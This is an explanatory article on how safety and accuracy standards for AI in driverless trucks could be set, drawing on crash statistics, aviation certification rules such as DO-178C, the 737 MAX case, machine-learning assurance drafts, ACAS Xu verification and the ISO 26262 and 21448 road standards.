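# Verified accuracy standards for AI in driverless trucks and other safety-critical roles

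## What accuracy, reliability and safety mean for a driving AI

A verified accuracy standard is a stated limit on a system's errors or failures. The system must meet that limit before it goes into use, and someone other than its developer must be able to check the evidence. For driverless trucks on US highways, such a standard would specify what a company has to prove about its software before a loaded tractor-trailer travels at 65 mph with nobody in the cab.

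Some of the semi-trucks already sharing Texas roads with ordinary traffic have no backup driver, according to Mogg's *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (2026). Aurora Innovation operates driverless trucks, and its partner Roush aims to be building them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that Aurora's competitor Kodiak says its trucks now complete the Dallas–Houston run without the safety observer taking control, and that it plans to remove the observer by the end of the year. How often an observer takes control is worth knowing, but how often a camera model misreads a picture and how often a truck hurts somebody are separate measures.

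### Accuracy, failure rate and harm

Accuracy is the share of examples in a fixed, labelled collection (a test set) that a model gets right, so it describes one model on one test set. The failure rate is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour, per mile or per use. It applies to the whole system, including the cameras, radar, the models that interpret their data, the software that plans a path, the brakes and any backups. Harm is what those failures do to people and property, which depends on the vehicle's speed and mass and on who is in its way.

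Suppose a component judges ten times a second whether the lane ahead is clear, and is right 99.9% of the time. It would get 36 of its 36,000 judgements wrong each hour, which is a mistake every 1.7 miles at 60 mph. Crashes by human drivers are far rarer. The counts in *Large Trucks* (2026), a fact sheet from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, work out to about one police-reported crash per 600,000 miles for a large truck, or one per 10,000 hours at 60 mph. The component would make 360,000 mistakes in those 10,000 hours. These figures don't show whether a truck that relies on it would crash more or less often than a human driver, because nobody has yet counted how many of the mistakes would affect braking or steering at a moment when it matters.

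At the same 99.9% accuracy, the danger depends on how the mistakes are spread over time. Driving software normally combines many frames before it acts, so a single bad frame may have no effect. If the mistakes were independent, three would fall in a row only about once in 28,000 hours. But if the same 36 mistakes all came in a row because the model could not recognise an unusual object, the truck would fail to recognise that object for 3.6 seconds, in which it would cover 317 feet at 60 mph.

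A plain accuracy score also counts every mistake equally, however dangerous it is. Mistaking a stopped van for a stopped truck does not change how the vehicle should drive, but mistaking the van for open road can kill someone. A second sensor may catch what the first one missed, unless the same glare or fog has disabled both.

A limit written purely as an accuracy percentage does not correspond to a fixed level of safety until someone has measured how often errors lead to crashes. If every wrong judgement killed someone, the component could be wrong no more than about 3 times in 100 billion judgements to match the death rate of human-driven trucks. That is ten nines of accuracy, which no test set could establish. If the rest of the system caught every error, 99.9% would be ample.

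Engineers define reliability as the chance that a system performs its specified function for a given time without failing. A truck that pulls over with a sensor fault every other day is unreliable, but it may be safe. A reliable truck, which never breaks down and always meets its specification, is still dangerous if that specification left out people walking on the shoulder at night.

### Which system, and under what conditions

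An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions. The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), in which the engineering standards body SAE International sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. Only systems at levels 3 to 5 count as an ADS. SAE International calls levels 1 and 2 "Driver Support Systems" because a person is still driving.

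Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here, and they differ in what the human has to do. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives lane centering combined with adaptive cruise control as an example of Level 2. The car steers and keeps its distance while the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3 the system drives by itself in certain places or traffic conditions, but the driver must take over when it reaches those limits. At Level 4 the system needs no human within its operating conditions, so designers can leave out the steering wheel and pedals. Robotaxis in Phoenix and Los Angeles are Level 4, and so is a truck with an empty cab. Level 5 vehicles, which could drive anywhere a person can, are not on the market.

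The "stated conditions" for a driving system are called its operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which it is designed to work. For a freight truck, the ODD might be one interstate between two terminals, in any weather except ice. Every failure rate applies to a particular ODD, so a company that adds night driving or a new state strictly needs to establish a new rate.

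The automation level also determines whose performance a road test measures. A million miles without a crash in a Level 2 car measure how well the software and an attentive human perform together. The same is true of a Level 4 truck tested with an observer aboard, unless the developer works out what would have happened without each intervention. If the observer never intervened, the test measures the software alone, and the remaining question is whether the truck has driven enough miles to judge its performance.

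### Checking the system, and who checks it

Engineers check a system through verification, which tests whether it meets its specification, and validation, which tests whether a system that meets the specification does its job safely in actual use. If the specification requires detecting a pedestrian at 500 feet in daylight, engineers verify this by placing pedestrians at that distance in daylight and counting detections. Validation has to uncover hazards that no one thought to specify, such as an overturned trailer. A test-set score is close to verification, with the test set standing in for the specification, so a system can score very well when little validation has been done.

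The United States uses self-certification, in which a manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards and then sells it. NHTSA checks afterwards and can investigate and order recalls. Europe uses type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it.

Self-certification works fairly well for most of what is in a car, because the standards contain tests that anyone with a track and instruments can repeat. A false declaration about braking distance would soon be discovered. Few such tests exist for an ADS. Federal standards mostly assume a human driver, and the Congressional Research Service found no standardized way to evaluate the safety of technologies at levels 2 to 4. Type approval would not by itself fix this, since an approving authority also needs a test to apply.

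Companies have filled the gap with their own judgement. Axios' *How safe is safe enough?*, written as Aurora was preparing its launch, described developers as essentially self-regulated, with each company deciding when it has met the working standard of "better than a human driver". The voluntary safety reports that developers file with NHTSA vary a good deal, and Axios noted that some "read like marketing brochures". One trucking company, Gatik, had brought in an outside auditor for parts of its safety argument.

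### How often human drivers crash

"Better than a human driver" can be measured against the human benchmark, which is the crash or injury rate of human drivers. The latest full year of official figures is 2024. The table combines NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026) with its fact sheet on large trucks. Where NHTSA gives no rate, the figure shown is NHTSA's count divided by its mileage figure.

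| United States, 2024 | All vehicles | Large trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 3,294 billion | 330 billion |
| Deaths | 39,254 | 5,340 |
| Deaths per 100 million miles | 1.19 | 1.62 |
| People injured per 100 million miles | 74 | 49 |
| Police-reported crashes per 100 million miles | 188 | 166 (trucks involved) |
| Injury crashes per 100 million miles | 51 | 37 (trucks involved) |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles | 1.70 | 1.58 |
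| Deaths per million hours at 60 mph | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The hourly rates in the last row are the ones to use later, because engineers in aviation and electronics state their limits per hour. Multiplying the death rate per mile by the speed gives the rate per hour, so 1.62 deaths per 100 million miles at 60 mph is 0.97 deaths per million hours of truck driving. At that rate, a single truck driving day and night would average one death about every 117 years. Sixty mph is a fair average for a truck on an interstate but too high for traffic as a whole. At 30 mph, the figure for all vehicles falls by half, to 0.36.

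The truck column counts all deaths in crashes that involved a large truck, whoever caused them, so the higher rate (1.62 against 1.19) does not mean that truck drivers are worse drivers. Per mile traveled, large trucks are involved in slightly fewer fatal crashes than the average vehicle. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* gives a much lower figure of 0.28 deaths per 100 million miles, but it counts only people inside the truck, so it does not measure the danger a truck poses to everyone else.

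The benchmark also changes over time. The death rate for all vehicles fell from 1.34 in 2022 to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), which also reports that deaths in large-truck crashes fell 7% to 4,982 in 2025. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the newest rate, 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which should be compared with the 1.05 for the same months of 2025 rather than with a full-year rate. A developer who promised in 2022 to match human drivers, and set the target at that year's rate, would by 2025 have been aiming for a death rate about a fifth too high.

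The average also covers many kinds of driving. NHTSA counts any truck over 10,000 pounds as a large truck, which includes many delivery vehicles, and three quarters of fatal large-truck crashes happen off the interstates. A driverless tractor-trailer that never leaves I-45 should be compared with human-driven tractor-trailers on similar roads, and the national rate is only a rough substitute. Among drivers in fatal crashes in 2024, 25% of those in passenger cars were over the 0.08 alcohol limit, compared with 4% of those in large trucks. Eliminating drunk driving therefore gives a robotaxi company a large advantage over the human average, but a truck company gains much less from it and has to find most of its advantage elsewhere.

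Even a perfect truck cannot bring the crash rate to zero, because other vehicles can still hit it. In 21% of fatal two-vehicle crashes between a large truck and a smaller vehicle, the front of the smaller vehicle hit the back of the truck. The front of the truck hit the back of the smaller vehicle in under 7%.

### Why trucks are a harder case than cars

Trucks crash less often than other vehicles, but their crashes are worse, mostly because trucks are so heavy. They cover 10% of the miles and make up only 5% of the vehicles in non-fatal crashes, yet 14% of road deaths occur in crashes that involve them. The heaviest trucks weigh 20 to 30 times as much as a car, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. When two vehicles collide and lock together, each changes speed in inverse proportion to its mass. If a truck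 weighs 20 times as much as a car and they collide at a closing speed of 60 mph, the car's speed changes by 57 mph and the truck's by 3 mph. In two-vehicle crashes between a large truck and a passenger vehicle, 96% of the occupants who died were in the passenger vehicle.

The risk of a driverless truck falls almost entirely on people who did not choose it. Truck occupants were 17% of the deaths in large-truck crashes in 2024. A fleet with empty cabs could therefore crash as often and as severely as human drivers do and still report fewer deaths, because nobody would be in the cab to die. The empty cabs would save lives, but the lower death count would not show that the AI drives better.

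IIHS reports that a loaded tractor-trailer also needs 20% to 40% more distance to stop than a car, and the gap widens on wet roads or with poorly maintained brakes. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so any vehicle needs about twice as much road to brake from 65 mph as from 45. These factors determine how far ahead the system must recognise an obstacle, and that distance can exceed the range at which its cameras reliably resolve one.

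Highway speeds also make it dangerous for a driving AI to stop when it can't determine how to proceed. A robotaxi on a city street can usually slow down and stop with little more than annoyance to other drivers, but a truck that stops in an interstate lane is an obstacle that fast-moving vehicles can hit. In 6.3% of the fatal two-vehicle crashes between a large truck and another vehicle that NHTSA recorded in 2024, the truck was stopped in the road.

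## How aviation sets failure limits and checks software against them

An airliner can't pull over when something breaks, so aviation regulators limit how often its systems may fail and check the evidence before the aircraft carries passengers. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this. Its central rule on system failures, section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is based on the principle that failures with worse effects must be rarer.

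FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) brought the rule's current wording into effect in September 2024. The rule sets its main limits in words and applies them to failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people in or around it, such as losing all rudder control, whichever parts caused it. A catastrophic failure condition, for example, must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the entire working life of all airplanes of that type combined. Revision B of an advisory circular, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the matching numbers and describes one accepted way of complying with the rule.

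| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to fly reliably | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 1 in 1 billion |

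These limits are order-of-magnitude figures. The FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic condition, because the failure rates of parts are seldom known precisely enough to justify a more exact cutoff.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The catastrophic limit goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents from all causes to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused roughly 10% of these, which left a budget of one per 10 million hours for all system failures together. Adding up every possible hazard to check it against that budget proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

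10⁻⁶ accidents per hour × 0.1 ÷ 100 conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

The figure therefore comes from a rough accident rate, a rough estimate and an assumption. An airplane with 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have ten times the total risk allowed.

Even with 100 conditions, the limit allows many catastrophes over the life of a large fleet. Suppose a successful type has 5,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 450 million hours in total. A single condition at the limit would probably never occur in that time, but 100 of them would produce about 45 catastrophes. Real airliners do far better, so much of their safety must come from something other than the limit. The FAA says that its probability values are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them because aircraft designed with them and the accompanying design rules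 have proved acceptably safe in service.

The British starting point of one severe accident per million hours happens to be close to the current truck benchmark of 0.97 deaths per million hours. But the 10% share for system failures would not carry over to a driverless truck. Most of the other 90% of aircraft accidents had causes outside the aircraft's systems, including pilot error. In a driverless truck, the software does the driving, so driving mistakes would also be system failures.

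### How a fault tree combines hardware failures

Engineers usually draw a fault tree to show that a design meets the limit. It starts with one failure condition at the top and branches down to the parts whose failures could cause it. The engineers add the probabilities of two unlikely failures if either alone would cause the condition, and multiply them if both must happen.

In a worked example from the FAA, one way a catastrophe can happen is if two parts fail, and the average flight lasts 2.5 hours. The first part fails once in 10 million hours, so the chance that it fails on a given flight is 2.5 in 10 million. The second part fails four times in a million hours, and nothing alerts the crew when it does. Mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has already failed can reach 4 in 1,000. Multiplying the two chances gives one in a billion per flight, or 0.4 in a billion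 per flight hour, which is within the limit.

The design is still unacceptable. A hidden failure can leave an airplane one failure away from a crash, and since 2024 the rule has capped the chance of such hidden failures at 1 in 1,000. The design would meet the cap only if mechanics checked the second part every 250 hours.

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If two computers each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of failures disable both computers at once, for example through a shared power supply, both will fail together about once in a million hours. These common-cause failures make the pair's failure rate about a hundred times the rate calculated by multiplying.

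If a manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures are independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure. With narrow exceptions, no single failure, however rare, may cause a catastrophe. Under the same rule, if low sun could blind two of a truck's cameras at once, losing both would count as a single failure.

### Why software has no failure rate

Fault-tree arithmetic suits parts that break at random. Software doesn't wear out; it fails because somebody made a mistake while specifying, designing or writing it. Every copy fails the same way on the same input, so a second computer running the same program gives no protection against this.

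One could define software's failure rate as how often inputs that trigger a fault occur in service. But nobody can run a test long enough to show that this rate is below one failure per billion hours. Under DO-178C, the international standard for airborne software, engineers therefore should not infer a failure rate from the assurance level to which they developed a program.

The alternative is development assurance, a planned series of steps to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and code. The number of steps depends on the worst failure condition the software could contribute to. Level A applies if that condition is catastrophic, level B if hazardous, level C if major and level D if minor. Software at level E can't affect safety, and DO-178C sets no objectives for it. Under the FAA's *AC 20 115D*, a developer using the standard should satisfy every objective for the assigned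 level.

Level A has 71 objectives, level B has 69 and level C has 62, according to the avionics-testing company Rapita Systems. The levels differ much more in how many objectives require an independent check, by somebody other than the person who did the work: 33 at level A, 21 at level B and 8 at level C.

Tracing is central to the method. Engineers start with what the system must do, break this into detailed software requirements, and write code for each one. They record the links in both directions, as Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* explains. They can then follow the links down from each requirement to check that it has been implemented and tested, and up from the code to find any that serves no requirement and might do something nobody intended.

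Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests run. This measure is called structural coverage, and it gets stricter from Level C to Level A. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is low, or if the pilot presses a test button. Level C requires the tests to run every statement, so one test that sounds the alarm could be enough. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false, which takes two tests. Level A also requires evidence that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four of the eight possible combinations. If the tests never run part of the code, a test or requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

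Completing the 71 objectives does not measure how often the software will fail, and no calculation connects them to a failure rate of one in a billion. People trust the method largely because the aircraft certified with it have a good record. The method also checks code against requirements, so it offers much less protection when a requirement is wrong.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* points out that an aircraft-level hazard analysis has to consider software that does something unintended as well as software that stops working. On the Boeing 737 MAX, unintended operation of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) proved fatal. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

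Boeing analysed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It classed the result as major in normal flight because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it. That classification determined how strict the rest of the analysis had to be. The rules allow a major failure condition to occur once in 100,000 flight hours and don't prohibit a single failure from causing it, so a design that depended on one sensor could pass.

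In October 2018, a false reading on Lion Air flight 610 repeatedly triggered MCAS. The same reading also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the captain's control column. The crew countered MCAS's nose-down movements more than 20 times before they lost control. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

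The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the nose-down movement in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Congressional investigators found that one of Boeing's own test pilots once took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. If Boeing had used the catastrophic classification, the rule would have forbidden the single-sensor design, however rarely the sensor failed.

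Congress ordered changes in 2020, and the FAA now advises manufacturers to verify that a crew will recognise each warning and can act in time, and to consult pilots and human-factors specialists. The agency still considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of crew error. Once a manufacturer has shown that the warnings are recognisable and the workload is reasonable, its analysis may treat the correct response as certain. The developer of a driverless truck could make the same mistake by assuming that a remote operator will answer promptly or that the driver behind the truck will brake.

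### What a trained network breaks

DO-178C assumes that people decided what each piece of code should do. A neural network instead gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts its weights, which can number in the millions, until its outputs match a set of examples well enough. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how this affects the usual evidence. The three are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

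The first problem with machine learning is that written requirements are incomplete. An engineer can require software to "detect every person on the runway" but cannot specify which patterns of pixels show a person, so the training images become a large part of the specification. If those images include nobody in a wheelchair, the specification has a gap that no reviewer will find by reading the requirements.

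Tracing also fails, because no particular weight in the network implements a particular requirement. An inspector can't look at one weight and say what it is for or whether it should be there.

Structural coverage is also almost meaningless for a neural network. In ordinary code, an untested input often leads to a branch that no test has run, and the coverage report shows the gap. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, without showing how the network will treat the next image.

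Developers train the network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller one in the aircraft, which can also change its outputs slightly. The network still gives consistent outputs for the same input, but it is difficult to check because engineers have no written description of the intended behaviour that is complete enough to compare it with.

### What Europe is drafting

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to fill the gap with what it calls learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the data and the training. It is meant to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in both.

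Developers first define the conditions in which the network will operate and the performance it must achieve. They then collect and label data, check that it is accurate and covers those conditions, and divide it into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing. They document the training so that an auditor can trace how a version was produced. Next they test the trained network on unseen data, examine how it responds to small disturbances in its input, and estimate how much worse it might perform in service than in the tests. Finally they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, confirm that the conversion has not degraded it, and test the complete system against its original requirements.

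Estimating performance in service is the hardest step. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects a quantified bound on this performance, supported by theory and extensive testing. Such bounds generally assume that the test data and the data encountered in service come from the same source. A new kind of runway light or an unusually smoky summer would break that assumption, even if the network stayed the same.

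EASA's concept paper sorts AI applications by how much authority the machine has. Level 1 applications assist a human, Level 2 applications work in a team with one, and Level 3 is "advanced automation". These levels are different from SAE International's driving levels. A truck with an empty cab would belong in EASA's Level 3, but the paper's second issue, from 2024, covers only Levels 1 and 2. EASA describes that issue as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance.

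The agency has since moved towards formal rules with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which responds to the requirements of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. EASA says the proposal is meant to support AI in the aviation fields that the Act identifies and to allow extension to others later. It covers supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data). Like the concept paper, it stops at Level 2. It defers Level 3, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), systems that reason from explicit rules, systems that combine learning with such rules, and generative AI such as language models.

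Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no machine-learning component at level A or B, where a failure could contribute to a catastrophic or hazardous condition. A developer also may not claim a lower level because the component is only a small part of a larger system. If road regulators adopted the same policy, a neural network could not yet make the judgements a driverless truck depends on most.

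### The joint standard and the American approach

European and American engineers are writing a common standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It adds a cycle of steps for data, training and model testing to the existing process for systems, software and hardware. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on what evidence levels A and B would need.

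The standard is also later than the mid-2026 date Bezzecchi and colleagues expected. It is still a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026, according to *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page for the European half of the committee. Companion reports on practical uses and on reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

The FAA has begun with individual products instead of general rules. Collins Aerospace gave it an easy first case, a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation, and the pilot can ignore its advice. It needs only level D assurance because its failure would matter little. Collins documented the network's design, training data, operating conditions and test results, and the FAA then agreed in writing on how such evidence could satisfy its existing rules. The case shows that a network can fit into the present system at level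 D.

The two regulators disagree about what kind of evidence should count most. The FAA objects that ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a network and pays too little attention to the finished product. The FAA wants measurements of the trained network, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and how completely the data covers the operating conditions. This is the closest aviation has come to a verified accuracy standard for AI. An inspector could test the network without having to trust the developer's records, although the result would be only as reliable as the test data.

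*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report for the FAA, came out in June after a three-year project on both kinds of evidence. It recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI, and concludes that assurance methods need significant advances before they can support the use of AI in safety-critical systems. One technique it assessed is run-time assurance, in which a simpler monitor checks the AI during operation and switches to a safe backup if the AI leaves agreed limits. This is attractive because engineers can certify the monitor and the backup by conventional means. In a truck, however, the monitor would still have to detect that the road ahead was blocked, which might require another trained network.

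### What the ACAS Xu proofs established

Mathematical proof provides evidence about a finished network without relying on sampling. The best-known attempt at such a proof is for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that advises whether to turn left, turn right or do nothing. An early version used a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, and both aircraft's speeds) and scores five possible pieces of advice.

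In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about such networks. Each network contains 300 units that either pass on their input or output zero. Once the program fixes which units are passing on their input, the network reduces to linear equations. The units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of these two states, too many to check one by one, but Reluplex rules out large groups of them together. It searches for an input within a stated range that would break a stated rule. If the search finishes without finding one, the rule holds for every input in that range.

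One rule was that a network must never prefer "clear of conflict", its advice to do nothing, when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The researchers proved this for all 42 networks they checked. Another rule limited how badly a network could score "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. They proved this for 41 of 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. A third rule was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice in a similar situation, and Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks. Ordinary testing could easily have missed those violations.

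The proofs cover much less than their descriptions suggest. The rule about approaching aircraft applied only when the two were between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart and each was flying at more than 950 feet per second. Aircraft approaching each other at those speeds would pass through that range in about 0.15 seconds. The proof does not establish that the network gives good advice outside that range, or even that the turn it recommends is in the right direction.

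They also did not prove that the aircraft would avoid each other, which depends on a long series of decisions and on how both aircraft move between decisions. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined this in 2022, assuming that the sensors were perfect, the drone obeyed every instruction at once, and the other aircraft flew in a straight line. Even under these favorable conditions, they found situations in which the ACAS Xu networks, despite their many proven properties, steered the drone into a collision.

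Rounding can also make a proof invalid for the software running on the aircraft. Some verification programs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used this difference to find inputs that fooled image-recognition networks at points where a verifier had certified the networks as safe.

Verification programs have since become much faster and can handle far larger networks. For driving, the harder problem is stating what to prove. "Straight ahead and approaching" can be written as limits on five numbers, but nobody can write "a person is lying in the lane" as limits on the millions of pixel values in a camera image. With images, researchers usually prove something narrower, that small changes to the pixels of a particular picture will not change the network's answer. That proof doesn't show the answer is correct, so a network that mistakes the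 person for a shadow could still pass if it makes the same mistake on every slightly changed version of the picture.

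## How road-vehicle standards and safety cases work

For driverless trucks, engineers use several voluntary standards, most of them from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). No single one limits catastrophic failures the way one regulation does in aviation. Each new standard addressed a danger that earlier ones had left out. The first, ISO 26262, covers equipment that malfunctions.

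### ISO 26262: harm from malfunctions

ISO 26262 dates from 2011 and at first covered only passenger cars. A second edition in 2018 added trucks and buses. The standard applies to a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their software. Engineers first identify what could go wrong with the vehicle as a whole, such as a truck steering without a command, and then rate each hazard on three scales.

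| Rating | Severity of injuries | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate | Very rare | At least 99% of people could avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | At least 90% could |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | (not used) | Over 10% of driving time | (not used) |

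The sum of the three ratings gives the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how strictly engineers must develop the system. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Losing the brakes on every wheel is a typical level D hazard, and a failed tail light is usually level A.

The severity scale has no level above a single death. A fault that sends a car into a tree and one that sends a loaded tractor-trailer into a bus both get the top rating of 3, so the standard requires no more of the truck.

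For each hazard, engineers write a safety goal, such as "the truck must not steer without a command". At level D, random hardware failures should violate a goal less than once in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is ten times looser than aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition. If a steering computer fails dangerously once in a million hours and a monitor catches 99% of those failures, uncaught failures occur once in 100 million hours, which is at the limit.

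The target applies to each goal separately. A truck with 100 level D goals, each exactly at the limit, would violate one of them about once in a million hours, which is close to the rate of deaths in crashes involving human-driven trucks. Many violations would hurt nobody, but meeting the hardware target alone does not guarantee that a driverless truck is safer than a human-driven one.

A developer can meet level D by combining two systems that each meet level B, provided they are independent. Independence is hard to show for neural networks. Two networks trained on the same pictures may both fail to recognise the same unusual object, which would be a common-cause failure even if they ran on separate computers.

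The 10⁻⁸ target does not cover software. For software, ISO 26262 relies on development methods that get stricter as the integrity level rises, as aviation does. These methods include requirement tracing and structural coverage, which do not work for a trained network.

### Why controllability assumes a human driver

Controllability is the chance that the driver, or someone else at the scene, reacts in time to prevent harm. Suppose a fault makes a vehicle drift slowly out of its lane at highway speed. A crash could be fatal, and the vehicle spends much of its time on highways, so severity is 3 and exposure is 4. If 99% of drivers could correct the drift by holding the wheel, controllability is 1 and the total is 8, or level B.

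With the cab empty, nobody can hold the wheel. Nearby drivers may get out of the way, but a developer can hardly count on 90% of them doing so. Controllability therefore becomes 3, which brings the total to 10, and the same fault now requires level D.

The evidence for a controllability rating can also be weak. A note in the standard describes a test with 20 drivers. If all 20 avoid the harm, the developer can be 95% confident that at least about 85% of drivers would, which is below the 90% needed for a rating of 2. Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS was a similar judgement.

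Without a driver, a truck also needs safeguards that keep it under control after a fault. The power steering in an ordinary car can switch itself off when it detects a fault and leave the driver to steer. A driverless truck that did this at 65 mph would probably crash, so it needs a second system that can keep steering until the truck has stopped somewhere safe. Aurora's trucks have redundant steering, braking, power and computing for this purpose, according to the company's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025). Aurora says there is a very small risk that a single cause would disable both a system and its backup, but gives no figure.

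### ISO 21448: harm from a system that works as designed

A driving AI can hurt someone even when the camera, wiring and computer all work perfectly, for example if the network misclassifies an overturned trailer as open sky. ISO 26262 rates malfunctions, so such cases fall under ISO 21448, published in 2022, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep in a car that needs supervision.

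Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. Engineers specify the system and list the hazardous ways it might behave. They set a behaviour aside if every hazard it creates is generally controllable or harmless. For the rest, they decide how much risk is acceptable, then look for weaknesses in the design and for the conditions that would expose them, such as low sun on a wet road. They improve the system or restrict its use, test it in known hazardous scenarios, and search for others. If the results support release, they write an argument for it and plan how to monitor the vehicles afterwards.

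The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely. Aurora, for example, classes a disabled vehicle on the shoulder as known and safe, because its trucks pass one every day. Icy roads are known and unsafe, so the company keeps its trucks off them. A helicopter landing on the highway was unknown but probably safe, because the truck can track and avoid an object it cannot classify.

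Scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe cause the most difficulty, and no developer can give a current example of one. Aurora gives a hypothetical example in which a developer who had never thought of oversized loads, such as wind turbine blades, might build a truck that tracked them badly. Once the problem is known, engineers can fix it or keep the truck away from such loads. They can count the unknown hazards they have found this way, but not those that remain.

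### Choosing how much risk to accept

ISO 21448 requires an acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk below which a system counts as safe enough to release, but does not supply one. Betschinske and colleagues list four principles that the standard offers as a basis for the criterion, and developers may use others.

- **As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).** The developer keeps reducing risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth.
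- **At least as good overall (GAMAB, from the French).** The new system must be no more dangerous than comparable systems already in use.
- **Positive risk balance.** The system must prevent more harm than it causes.
- **Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM).** The system may add only a small fraction to the death rate of the age group least likely to die.

GAMAB and MEM can give different answers for the same truck. In the usual MEM calculation, which comes from railway engineering, the lowest death rate is 2 per 10,000 people a year, and one technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people. Crashes involving large trucks killed 5,340 people in the United States in 2024, in a population of about 340 million, which is 1.6 per 100,000. If driverless trucks replaced every human-driven one and matched that record, they would satisfy GAMAB but exceed the MEM limit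 by more than half. This is a rough use of MEM, because it averages the risk over the whole population, but it shows that whether a truck passes can depend on which criterion the developer chooses, and the standard leaves that choice to the developer.

A positive risk balance can also hide who bears the risk. A truck that prevented 100 deaths among car occupants but caused 20 extra deaths among people on the shoulder would easily meet that test. The University of Miami law professor Widen and the Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman argue that to be "safe enough", a vehicle must be safer than a human driver, must not drive negligently, and must not transfer risk from one group to another. They also want developers to follow the industry's safety standards, because before launch the claim that a vehicle is safer than a human driver is only a prediction, and following the standards gives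 some reason to believe it.

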